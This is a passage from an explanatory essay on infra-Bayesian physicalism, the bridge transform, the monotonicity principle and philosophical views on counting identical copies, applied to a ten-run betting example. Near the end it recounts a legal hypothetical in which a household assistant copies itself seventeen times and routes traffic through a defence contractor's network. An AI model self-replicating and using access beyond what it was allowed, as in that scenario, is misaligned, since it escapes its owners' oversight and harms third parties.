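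A broad notion of running can also help. In the earlier example with transparent boxes, a predictor proves what G would do on seeing an empty box and fills the box accordingly. The contents then depend on G's output for that input, so the output is manifest even though no computer executes G on that input. An IBP agent that sees the empty box can correctly infer that the world depends on what it does there. For a selfish IBP agent, the best experienced history is worth $1,001,000 if its policy is to leave the $1,000 on seeing an empty box, and $1,000 if its policy is to take it, so the agent chooses the better policy of leaving it.

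### Showing that a program does not run

The 2021 transform can be used to show that a program runs, but never that it doesn't. Suppose the transform contains a contribution with some weight on (y, α, x), and we shrink α to a smaller set that still contains y. With a smaller α, the formula for θₛ discards more weight, so θₛ can only get smaller. Θ already contains every contribution smaller than its members, so the new contribution also belongs to the transform. We can shrink α all the way to {y}, which means that every program runs.

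In the lamp example, the probability that the world doesn't run the program can be anywhere from 0 to 0.5. If the lamp had no connection with the program, the range would be 0 to 1, so the world might still run it. Kosoy explained to Filan that any description of the world might be coarse. Physicists might one day find structure beneath quantum fields, and that structure might run programs that nobody suspected.

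This affected how *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* could state its results. The paper assumes that every measurement obeys the Born rule, the standard formula for the probabilities of quantum measurements, but leaves the correlations between measurements open. The upper probability that the world runs an agent on a given history is then always 1, which doesn't distinguish between histories, so the paper studies the upper probability that the world does not run the agent on a given history. This probability is close to 1 for sets of histories that are very improbable under the Born rule, and close to 0 for very probable ones.

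The theory does not agree exactly with the usual quantum probabilities, and under it the world does not run the agent on only one course of events. The paper therefore describes the theory as a form of many-worlds interpretation, although both the exact agreement and the single course of events might hold as the number of possible actions grows. Kosoy had been more optimistic in the 2022 interview and said that the approach has no multiverse outside unusual experiments that an agent performs on itself.

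An agent cannot rule out that a program is running, and this also restricts what the agent can want. If it would prefer the program not to run, its worst case is the same whatever it does. This leads to the monotonicity principle, which requires that running more computations never makes an outcome worse.

In April 2025, Ogren published a conservative bridge transform that removes the restriction, and he credits the mathematics to Kosoy. It starts from the original transform, which he calls liberal, and keeps only the contributions that leave as much open as possible, those where enlarging α or adding weight would break the rules. It then applies every function s to them, as before, and adds the mixtures and smaller contributions needed to make a proper set. Kosoy interprets the result to mean that a program doesn't run unless the hypothesis contains a reason why it must.

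In the lamp example, among contributions that sum to 1, only those that give "not run" its full share of the overlap survive, and they all put the probability of "not run" at exactly 0.5. If the lamp has no connection with the program, all surviving contributions that sum to 1 have the program not running.

| Lamp's connection with the program | "Not run", liberal transform | "Not run", conservative transform |
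|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Partial, as in the example | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Complete | 0 | 0 |

The figures cover only contributions that sum to 1.

Kosoy and Appel warned in 2021 that a repair of this kind would spoil another property. With the liberal transform, an agent that narrows its beliefs also narrows its conclusions: if Θ₁ is a subset of Θ₂, then Br(Θ₁) is a subset of Br(Θ₂). Ogren shows that the conservative transform lacks this property, using a counterexample with one physical state and two computational universes, 1 and 2.

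Suppose the agent is completely ignorant about which computational universe is correct. Nothing physical depends on the answer, so the conservative transform gives weight only to α = {1, 2}, and the program does not run. The agent then becomes certain that 1 is correct. Certainty about the correct universe makes the program count as run, so the transform now gives weight only to α = {1}. The agent has only ruled out a possibility, yet it reaches a conclusion that it had previously excluded. Under the liberal transform, α = {1} was already possible before the agent became certain.

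Ogren describes the conservative answer under complete ignorance as a confident statement that computations and physics have no connection, which is a strong conclusion to draw from knowing nothing. Kosoy thinks the original asymmetry still affects learning, so that an agent can learn that a program is running but can't confidently learn that one is not, even if its hypotheses can now express that claim.

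Ogren also proves that the conservative transform can produce all hypotheses of the following kind, and no others. Each is a set of contributions over pairs (y, α), with y always in α. If it allows a pair (y, α), it must also allow α to occur with any other member of α as the correct computational universe. Such a hypothesis therefore can't be certain that 7 × 9 is 63 in a world where nothing computes 7 × 9.

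### The ten-run example

In the ten-run example, let h be the history that all instances of G share when they decide whether to buy. Changing G's output on h from "buy" to "decline" would change one ticket order after heads and ten after tails. In both cases, the physical states for "buy" and "decline" don't overlap, so the total variation distance is 1 and G's output on h is manifest. The distance can't exceed 1, so the nine extra orders after tails don't increase it.

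The same holds for what happens next, provided that each instance later sees its balance and acts on what it sees. If G's rule is to buy at price x, the world runs G on these histories:

| Coin | Machines | Histories on which the world runs G | Gain in that history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1 | h, then h followed by a loss | −x |
| Tails, if only the robot ran | 1 | h, then h followed by a win | 1 − x |
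| Tails | 10 | h, then h followed by a win | 1 − x |

The two rows for tails have the same manifest facts. A selfish IBP agent cares only about the histories on which the world runs its code, so it assigns both rows the same loss. Since the coin is fair, the expected gain from buying is 1/2 − x, as it was for AIXI. G should therefore pay up to 1/2, even if there were nine billion simulators.

An agent following SSA also pays 1/2, but it does so by dividing its credence in tails among ten positions, and the IBP agent has no such positions to divide credence among. Kosoy told Filan that "there's no such thing as number of copies". She argued that the number has no clear meaning, since a single computer might compute every byte twice to guard against cosmic rays, and nobody can say whether that makes two copies or one. It also makes no difference to the IBP agent whether some of the simulators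 merely replay recordings, although this earlier changed the price for an agent that adds up its instances' winnings.

If nothing runs G after heads, G's policy affects its loss only after tails, so G should buy at any price below 1.

The theory also determines how G should plan if the experimenter will switch off the simulators in an hour and leave the robot running. After tails, the world runs G on histories that continue past the hour, because the robot continues. The simulators' histories are the beginnings of the robot's. G can therefore spend the whole hour on plans that only the robot could carry out, without needing a credence that it is the robot.

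All of these results depend on the runs being identical. Suppose each run also receives one random bit, as in the example for Neal's method. After heads, the world runs G on a single history, with either a 0 or a 1. After tails, the probability that both bits appear among the ten runs is

$$1 - 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} = \tfrac{511}{512}$$

The manifest facts then almost always include G's outputs on two different histories, and its loss function has to specify how to combine them.

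### Whether manifest facts are objective

The theory aims to describe the world from no particular standpoint, but the bridge transform takes an agent's beliefs as input. If the agent is certain of a mathematical fact, the transform makes that fact manifest in every physical state. Two agents who agree completely about the physical state of the world might therefore disagree about which programs it runs, only because one of them knows more mathematics.

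Kosoy and Appel suggest that the disagreement may be only apparent, because an agent that has learned a fact is part of the physical world and its memory now records the fact. Another agent who knows this should agree that the fact is manifest. Kosoy and Appel hope that someone will develop this possibility into a formal theory.

The reply works only for worlds that contain the agent who knows the fact. Suppose G has calculated a digit of π and then considers a hypothetical world with no computers, no mathematicians and no G. Nothing in that world records the digit, but the digit is still manifest under G's hypothesis because G is certain of it. The reply also doesn't cover mistaken certainty. If G is certain of a wrong digit, its beliefs exclude the correct computational universe, and a better-informed agent has no reason to accept G's conclusion about what is manifest.

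Kosoy told Filan that she expected a theorem on agreement between physicalist agents. In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that rational agents who start from the same prior can't knowingly disagree. His theorem need not apply to Cartesian agents, because each has a prior defined from its own viewpoint. One might therefore conclude that it is in a simulation while its neighbour does not. Physicalist agents describe the world in shared terms, and Kosoy conjectured that this would prevent such disagreements. The conjecture remains unproved, and agents that describe the world in the same terms could still have different priors.

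One can also accept the mathematics but doubt the metaphysics. The theory makes an assignment of outputs to programs a basic part of every hypothesis, alongside the physical state. Someone who thinks the world consists only of matter, and that programs are a way of describing it, may see no reason to include that assignment. Kosoy has since renamed the theory formal computational realism, partly because she thinks it can be read as a rejection of physicalism. On this reading, a physical theory has no meaning until it is combined with beliefs about computable mathematics.

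### The lack of learning guarantees

Solomonoff induction has a limit on its total surprise, which is one of the main reasons to trust it. IBP has no comparable result. Kosoy and Appel argued for dropping bridge rules partly on the grounds that agents should learn faster without them, but they had not proved this in 2021. In her interview with Filan, Kosoy outlined the kind of theorem she expected. It would show that if an agent can do a harmless experiment that reveals which universe it is in, it loses little more than if it had known from the start. More than three years after the theory appeared, Ogren still called the missing connection to learning theory its biggest gap.

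No agent can safely learn about an arbitrary physical world, because one wrong action may do permanent damage. Kosoy has sketched a definition of learning that avoids this risk because the agent learns only about mathematics. Her agent has a simulator that runs any computation it receives, a learner that chooses which computations to run and studies the results, and a controller that deals with the outside world. The learner first trains on the simulator alone, then writes a program for the controller. The agent's beliefs about the physical world stay fixed in the prior, and with enough computing time it should get better at working out what to do given those beliefs.

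The sketch ignores the side effects of computations during training. This is a significant concession for a theory where running a computation can matter in itself, since the learner might simulate beings whose experiences count. Kosoy accepts it because otherwise the agent couldn't experiment freely.

Multiple instances of the learner create a further problem. The learner has to choose some of its tests at random, because the worst-case rule allows programs to behave differently on the inputs that a predictable learner would test. Random tests occasionally give misleading results, which normally matters little. But if a world runs the learner many times with different random choices, some instance will almost certainly get misleading results, and its mistake becomes a manifest fact. Kosoy's definition therefore lets a randomised policy be scored by the loss of a slightly different policy,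 plus a penalty for the difference.

Kosoy expects agents of this kind to treat digits of π more sensibly than updateless agents whose decisions depend on how much mathematics their programmers knew. In a repeated counterfactual mugging, the agent would learn the digit and stop paying if every round used the same one, but would keep paying if each round used a new digit. She has not yet worked out exactly when this holds.

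## How much additional instances count

After tails, ten machines run G instead of one, and all ten win or lose together. Infra-Bayesian physicalism treats the ten wins as one, while a programmer who adds up the winnings treats them as ten. More generally, if ten identical wins matter v times as much as a single win, G's highest price at the coin's even odds is

$$\frac{v}{v+1}$$

This gives 0.50 when v is 1 and 10/11 when v is 10. Nothing in the bet determines what v should be.

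How much an extra run counts depends on whether it stays identical to the others. Once a run has received different inputs, it has memories and plans that no other run has, and ending it destroys them. The case for counting it separately is then much the same as for a second person. A run that stays identical to another from start to finish contains no thought that the other lacks, and philosophers disagree about whether it adds anything.

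### Two experiences or one

In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asks whether two brains in exactly the same conscious state produce two streams of experience that are alike, or only one. He calls the first view Duplication and the second Unification. Under Unification, the second brain is a redundant support for the same stream. Bostrom treats whether there are two people as a separate question, since one person might have two experiences at once.

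The choice between Duplication and Unification has practical consequences. Suppose a technician is about to copy a brain that is in severe pain. If Duplication is true, the copy adds a second pain, which is a strong reason not to make it. If Unification is true, the copy adds no pain, and neither would torturing someone if an exact match for the resulting brain state already existed elsewhere.

Bostrom's main argument against Unification starts from cosmological evidence that the universe is quite likely infinite. Random local processes have some chance of producing a brain in any given state, so an infinite universe almost certainly contains every possible brain state, whatever anyone does. If Unification were true, every possible experience would then already exist, and nobody could cause or prevent any pain. Bostrom finds it far more plausible that Unification is false.

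He makes a parallel argument about evidence. Astronomers measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation as 2.7 kelvin. In an infinite universe, some observers see a reading of 3.1 because of a fault or a hallucination. If the true value is 2.7, far more observers see 2.7, so that reading is evidence for the true value. But Unification allows only one copy of each exact experience, and there are presumably as many exact experiences of seeing 3.1 as of seeing 2.7. The two readings would then be equally common whatever the true temperature was, and we would learn nothing about it from seeing either one.

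Bruno Marchal (2008), replying on the everything-list, called the ethical argument wishful thinking. He held that ethics survives even if every experience occurs, because some occur relatively more often than others. He was partly right, since an unwelcome conclusion about ethics isn't evidence about how many experiences there are. His objection is weaker against the argument about evidence, because anyone who trusts the measurement has to explain why it is informative. His appeal to relative frequency also restores much of what Duplication was meant to provide. If an experience can be more or less frequent, an act can produce more of it, whether we describe the result as two experiences or as one with a greater weight.

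Duplication doesn't fully solve the problem either, because in an infinite universe each experience already occurs infinitely often, and one more leaves the total infinite. Bostrom would have to count something else, such as occurrences per unit of volume. A single act can't change that density, but a policy can if copies of the agent throughout the universe all follow it.

Unification has had few defenders. Zuboff (1990), in *One Self*, asks you to imagine lying unconscious beside your duplicate while surgeons exchange small parts of your bodies, one at a time, until they have exchanged everything. You don't seem to switch places at any step, yet by the end you seem to have done so. Zuboff concludes that one person has both bodies and will experience both awakenings. Bostrom replies that Duplication can describe the case without difficulty, because each brain has its own stream of experience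 at every moment, whether we say that the brains changed places or that they exchanged their matter. Zuboff's case raises a question about which person is which, but it doesn't settle how many experiences there are.

The essay *the ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds* uses the name Ignore-Copies for the view that the number of physical copies of an experience is not well defined and therefore can't matter. That doesn't follow, since it can matter how cloudy the sky is even though nobody can say exactly how many clouds are in it. The essay also describes a tension with the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every outcome of a measurement occurs in some branch of reality. Branches have different weights, which act as probabilities, and someone who holds that extra copies never matter needs a reason to care more about the heavier branches.

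### One circuit becomes two

If two runs produce two experiences, there should be some point at which one run becomes two. Bostrom imagines a computer made of copper wires that runs a conscious mind together with its simulated surroundings. He turns it into two computers in stages:

1. Current flows through an ordinary wire.
2. Someone imagines a plane along the length of the wire, which no current happens to cross.
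3. A thin sheet of insulation goes in where the imaginary plane was.
4. The two halves of the wire move far apart.

The same treatment applies to every wire, memory cell and logic gate. Imagining a plane through them changes nothing, and moving apart two halves that already work independently seems to change nothing important. Bostrom therefore says the duplication happens when the insulation goes in. Before that, if the upper half of a wire had been blocked, current would have flowed through the lower half instead. Afterwards, each half could process its own inputs.

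The number of minds thus depends on what the machine would have done in other circumstances, as does Chalmers's answer to whether it ran the program. Maudlin's objection applies here too. Inserting the insulation doubles the amount of experience, even though no current changes course and every event in the computation stays the same. An operator could double and halve the amount of pleasure or pain by sliding the insulation in and out, without adding any matter to the machine.

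Thick wires are a milder version of the case. Bostrom's account gives a computer with double-thickness wires one experience, because its halves can't work separately, whereas UDASSA gives it twice the weight of a thin one. *Double-thick transistors and other subjective phenomena* argues that a thick computer is not like two people in a box, because it runs the same program as a thin one and so gives the same answer when asked how many people are inside. Thickness can affect its choices only if the program measures its own thickness and its preferences depend on the result.

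This shows that thickness doesn't affect what the program does, but neither does adding a second computer in another room, which also orders one dinner. The difference is outside the program, where two computers place two orders and a thick computer places one. Likewise, nine simulators buy nine tickets, but the robot would not buy any more tickets if its wires were ten times as thick.

Bostrom also considers splitting the circuit only partly. An engineer might double each logic gate and rejoin the two outputs before the next gate. This doesn't produce a second experience, since no single gate does enough to support one. If the doubled stretches become longer, one will eventually be large enough to have supported an experience on its own. Only that part of the experience then exists twice. By this reasoning, the computer in Kosoy's example, which calculates every byte twice, runs one mind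 because the duplicated pieces are too small.

The answer is less clear when every part of the insulation has some probability of letting a signal through at each moment. By luck, nothing might cross during a whole run. The halves would then behave as if they were separate, although the insulation never reliably separated them. Bostrom suggests that running a program requires some reliability. Since reliability comes in degrees, he asks whether there might be 1.78 experiences in such a case.

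The problem also arises with a single computer. Suppose each of its gates gives the right output with probability 0.99. The chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error is about 1 in 23,000, but with enough attempts some run will succeed. Bostrom distinguishes three explanations of such a run:

- The gates contain reliable mechanisms that a random device could have disabled but did not. The computer ran the program.
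- The random device disabled some mechanisms, and those gates gave the right output by luck. The computer only appeared to run the program.
- The gates have no reliable mechanism inside them, and each is simply 99 per cent likely to respond correctly. The computer ran the program to some degree.

In the last case, an engineer could make the gates gradually less reliable until their outputs were pure noise. Bostrom finds it implausible that all the experience would vanish at some exact level of reliability. He proposes instead that the quantity of experience falls smoothly, so that a machine might support, say, 0.85 of a mind. The mind would notice no difference. A pain would feel just as bad, but there would be less of it, in the sense that there is less pain when one person suffers than when two do.

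| Case | Experiences under Duplication | Experiences under Unification |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary computer | 1 | 1 |
| Wires twice as thick | 1 | 1 |
| Complete insulation between two halves | 2 | 1 |
| Every gate doubled, outputs rejoined | 1 | 1 |
| One long stretch doubled | 2 for that stretch, 1 for the rest | 1 |
| Lucky run on gates that are themselves unreliable | Between 0 and 1 | Between 0 and 1 |

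The last row shows that Unification faces the same difficulty with fractions, which counts against using them as an objection to Duplication. Someone who dislikes fractions can say it is indeterminate whether the machine ran the program. Bostrom replies that a fractional count might then be a more precise version of the ordinary concept. The difference would usually be small for G. For example, if one of the nine simulators counted as only 0.85 of a run, a programmer who added up the winnings would lower the highest price from 0.909 to 0.908.

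### A hundred identical worlds

A person can accept that there are ten experiences and still doubt that they are worth ten times as much as one. Dai (2009), in *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, describes a choice that separates the number of experiences from their value. A being called Omega tells you that all of humanity lives in a simulation. There are 100 identical, deterministic copies of the simulation, running in step in different parts of the universe. The organisation that runs them is almost out of money, and Omega lets you choose between two plans.

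| Plan | What happens | Expected number of surviving copies |
|---|---|---|
| A | 99 copies stop and one continues | 1 |
| B | 1 per cent chance that all 100 continue, 99 per cent chance that none does | 1 |

A utilitarian who adds up the value of each copy is indifferent. Dai prefers A and expects that most people would. He attributes this to an intuition he calls "identical copy immortality", that extra copies of a person add little value and losing some matters little as long as one survives. Many people also see little value in filling the universe with identical copies of one happy mind, which he takes as further evidence of the intuition.

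Let V(n) be the value of n identical copies, with V(0) = 0. Preferring A means that

$$V(1) > \tfrac{1}{100}\,V(100)$$

Unification satisfies this condition by making V(100) equal to V(1), but many other rules satisfy it too. If value grows with the square root of the number of copies, 100 copies are worth ten times as much as one, and A is still ten times as good as B. Ten runs of G would then be worth about 3.16 times as much as one, and G would pay up to 0.76. Dai's example therefore gives a reason to discount identical copies but doesn't determine by how much. In the comments, he asks whether his preference comes from a partial belief in Unification or from a separate ethical judgement that two identical streams of experience are not twice as valuable as one.

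One commenter prefers A out of caution, since a certain good is better than a 1 per cent chance of a hundred times as much. Another replies that people are cautious with money because their last $100 matters less to them than their first. Someone who is cautious about copies for the same reason must already think that later copies matter less, which is what needs explaining. A variation in which the 100 simulations contain 100 different populations helps to separate caution from the view that identical copies matter less. Someone who still prefers to save one population for certain is avoiding risk, and their choice in Dai's original case did not depend on the copies being identical.

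A different reply defends indifference between the plans. If somebody else is already running 50 more copies that will certainly continue, Plan B no longer threatens to end everything and looks about as good as A. The commenter who gives this example thinks other copies probably exist somewhere anyway, so indifference is counterintuitive but not wrong. The reply is more persuasive against Dai's intuition about A than against discounting extra copies in general. Anyone who thinks extra copies add little should regard both plans as unimportant when the other 50 are running, and may be close to indifferent for that reason.

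Discounting also raises a question about distant copies. If other possible worlds, or other branches of a quantum universe, contain people identical to us, then identical copy immortality seems to imply that our own deaths hardly matter. Dai notes that the intuition does not fully extend to those cases, and that nobody seems to have a theory of why.

A commenter on the essay points out that the problem disappears once the copies have diverged. Another asks which eight we should stop if we had nine identical copies of Bob and one copy of Alice and could keep only two. A rule that adds equal value for each copy gives no reason to keep Alice rather than a second Bob. The commenter would stop eight Bobs, which leaves one of each.

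### The red room and the green room

Infra-Bayesian physicalism avoids Dai's problem because it doesn't count identical runs. But the 2021 version restricts how an agent can value runs that differ, because under its monotonicity principle, running more computations never makes an outcome worse.

Kosoy explains the principle with a selfish agent that has no memory and can have only two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. The world may run the agent in neither room, in one of them or in both. The principle requires its losses L to satisfy

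$$L(\text{neither}) \ge L(\text{red}) \ge L(\text{both}), \qquad L(\text{neither}) \ge L(\text{green}) \ge L(\text{both})$$

The agent may prefer red to green or green to red. But no outcome can be worse than being run nowhere, and none can be better than being run in both rooms.

Suppose the green room is a torture chamber, and the designers give the agent the losses in the middle column below. These losses violate the principle because the green room is worse than not being run, and adding it to the red room makes things worse. Kosoy and Appel prove that the agent will then behave as if it had a different loss function that obeys the principle. For each row, the agent assumes the highest loss among that row and every row in which the world runs more.

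| Where the world runs the agent | Loss its designers wrote | Loss it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Neither room | 10 | 15 |
| Red room only | 2 | 8 |
| Green room only | 15 | 15 |
| Both rooms | 8 | 8 |

If the agent seems to be running only in the red room, it can't rule out an unnoticed run in the green room, so it acts on a loss of 8. It therefore has no reason to prevent a further run in the torture chamber. It also regards being run only in that chamber as no worse than not being run at all.

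The principle implies that death is the worst outcome for a selfish agent and that extra copies never do harm. For an agent that cares about the whole world, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything, and adding a separate world full of misery can't make things worse. Most people disagree because they can imagine lives worse than death.

Kosoy and Appel also proposed a specific loss for selfish agents:

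$$L_{\text{phys}} = \min_{h \in X}\; \max_{d \text{ extending } h} L(d)$$

Here X is the set of histories the agent experiences, and d is a complete life. If a history breaks off early, the maximum completes it with the worst possible continuation, which makes death the worst outcome. The minimum then selects the history with the lowest loss, so the agent's loss is that of its best-off copy. If one copy has a complete life with a loss of 2 and another has one with a loss of 9, the agent's loss is 2, and torturing the second copy wouldn't change it.

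They call this definition somewhat arbitrary. Kosoy says a sum over programs could also obey the principle, but that taking the minimum seemed less extreme. The minimum still gives a selfish agent a strange incentive. If the agent could start a simulation of itself that lived the best possible life, it would have no selfish reason to care what happened to its other runs.

Kosoy and Appel suggested four responses to the conflict with human preferences. They thought it most plausible that perfect physicalists must obey the principle and that humans are not perfect physicalists, since our ancestors faced no evolutionary pressure to be. A theory of human values might then need to describe Cartesian agents in a physicalist universe, perhaps with an extra hypothesis about which of several copies "I" will be. Alternatively, the formalism may be flawed. They mentioned the kind of repair that Ogren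 later published, but expected it to damage the agent's ability to learn.

Another response is that no living agent has experienced death, so a reasonable agent always gives some probability to an afterlife, which makes death better than the worst case. A person who prefers death to a terrible life might then have the same values as a monotonic agent but different beliefs. This seems to misdescribe people who prefer death because they expect it to end their experience. The remaining option was to accept the principle and its consequences. A year later, Kosoy said that every solution she knew still required accepting something strange.

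Ogren's conservative transform (2025) lets the designers keep the losses in the table and lets an agent try to avoid being run in the green room. Ogren adds that, under this transform, a selfish agent with several copies can have many kinds of loss function. It could count only the loss of its worst-off copy, for example, or average over the different histories that its copies experience.

It still can't add up identical runs of itself, because they add no manifest facts. An agent that cares about other things can avoid this limit. Kosoy and Appel describe how an agent could value the amount of diamond in the world by assigning losses to computations that simulate the world's physics. A G built this way could value the money in ten bank accounts, since ten payments differ from one in the simulated world.

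### Counting copies of AI systems

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) ask how many agents there are when an AI system copies itself. They imagine a household assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to improve a slow internet connection. With help from other companies' systems, the copies end up routing traffic through a defence contractor's network, which is a crime. The assistant and its copies might be one agent, because they started out identical, or eighteen, because each has its own task and memory.

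Arbel and colleagues propose two kinds of identification for legal purposes. "Thin" identification connects each action to a human who may be responsible for it. "Thick" identification picks out lasting units with coherent goals, so that penalties fall on something they can deter. AI systems would act through a new kind of corporation that holds property, and the authors expect systems that share goals to group themselves together. Many copies with the same goals could then count as one agent. This is a sensible way to assign liability, but it doesn't show how much the copies' interests matter. The authors say their case for governing AI systems directly does not depend on whether the systems are conscious.

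Yoshizawa and Kanai (2026), in *Functional Selves and AI Welfare*, define a functional self as an organisation of memories, beliefs and goals that a system treats as its own and uses to guide its behaviour. Two machines have the same functional self if their memories, beliefs and goals are the same and play the same roles. Each machine is a separate candidate for moral concern, but the two have the same interests because these contents are the same.

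They therefore think that deleting one of two identical copies need not frustrate any interest, since the same projects continue in the other. As the copies acquire different memories and commitments, deleting one destroys more that exists nowhere else, so the potential harm grows. This view also keeps the number of candidates for moral concern manageable. If every run counted separately, a popular AI character could produce an enormous number of them, and anyone could multiply the weight of its interests by starting more runs.

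The argument assumes that welfare consists in achieving goals or satisfying desires. Yoshizawa and Kanai accept that if welfare depends on experience, each run may have to count separately, for the reason Bostrom gave when discussing copies of a brain in pain. They also allow that an agent may be committed to having its own particular run continue.

That exception covers more cases than it seems to. If ten copies all want somebody to prove a theorem, one proof satisfies them all. But if each wants money in its own account, satisfying them takes ten payments, even though they would all state their desire in the same words. The same applies to instances of G that care about their own gains and losses, so counting by content doesn't automatically reduce their ten interests to one.

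Identical runs are also less common in practice than in philosophical examples. The seventeen copies in the network example have different jobs and would diverge as soon as they started work, so counting by content and counting by run would give increasingly similar totals.

### Prices for nine extra runs

To compare these views in the ten-run example, assume that a ticket matters only through its effect on the run that holds it. Without this assumption, Unification would not determine the price, because ten accounts contain ten sums of money even if there is only one experience of winning. The table gives the highest price that G should pay in three versions of the bet. In the first, the original, all ten runs stay identical. In the second, the runs have all diverged from one another before the payout, and all ten tickets still pay after tails. In the third, only the robot's ticket pays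 after tails, and the nine simulators lose their money and remain identical to one another.

| How the runs count | Runs stay identical | Runs have diverged | Only the robot's ticket pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplication, adding up all runs | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Duplication, averaging over runs | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Unification, adding up distinct experiences | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| Square-root discount for identical runs | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.20 |
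| Best-off copy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Counting interests by content gives the same prices as Unification in the first two versions, as long as the interests don't concern each run's own account.

The change from identical to diverged runs can be gradual. Suppose each run receives b random bits before the payout, and G counts each distinct experience once. After tails, the expected number of distinct experiences among the ten runs is

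$$2^b\left[1 - \left(1 - 2^{-b}\right)^{10}\right]$$

This number replaces v in the price formula. With one random bit it is about 2, so G pays up to 0.67. With ten bits it is almost 10, so G pays up to 0.909. These prices equal the credences in tails that Neal's method gave for the same amounts of noise. A programmer who accepts Unification and keeps the coin's even odds would therefore have G bet as Neal recommends, without adopting his view of evidence.

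The best-off-copy rule gives 0.50 in every version. In the last version, a selfish agent that follows the rule pays up to 0.50 for a ticket that loses money on nine of the ten machines even when the coin lands tails, because it counts only the robot's win. The 2025 version also allows a selfish agent to follow its worst-off copy. That agent would pay nothing for the ticket, since some copy loses money whichever way the coin lands.
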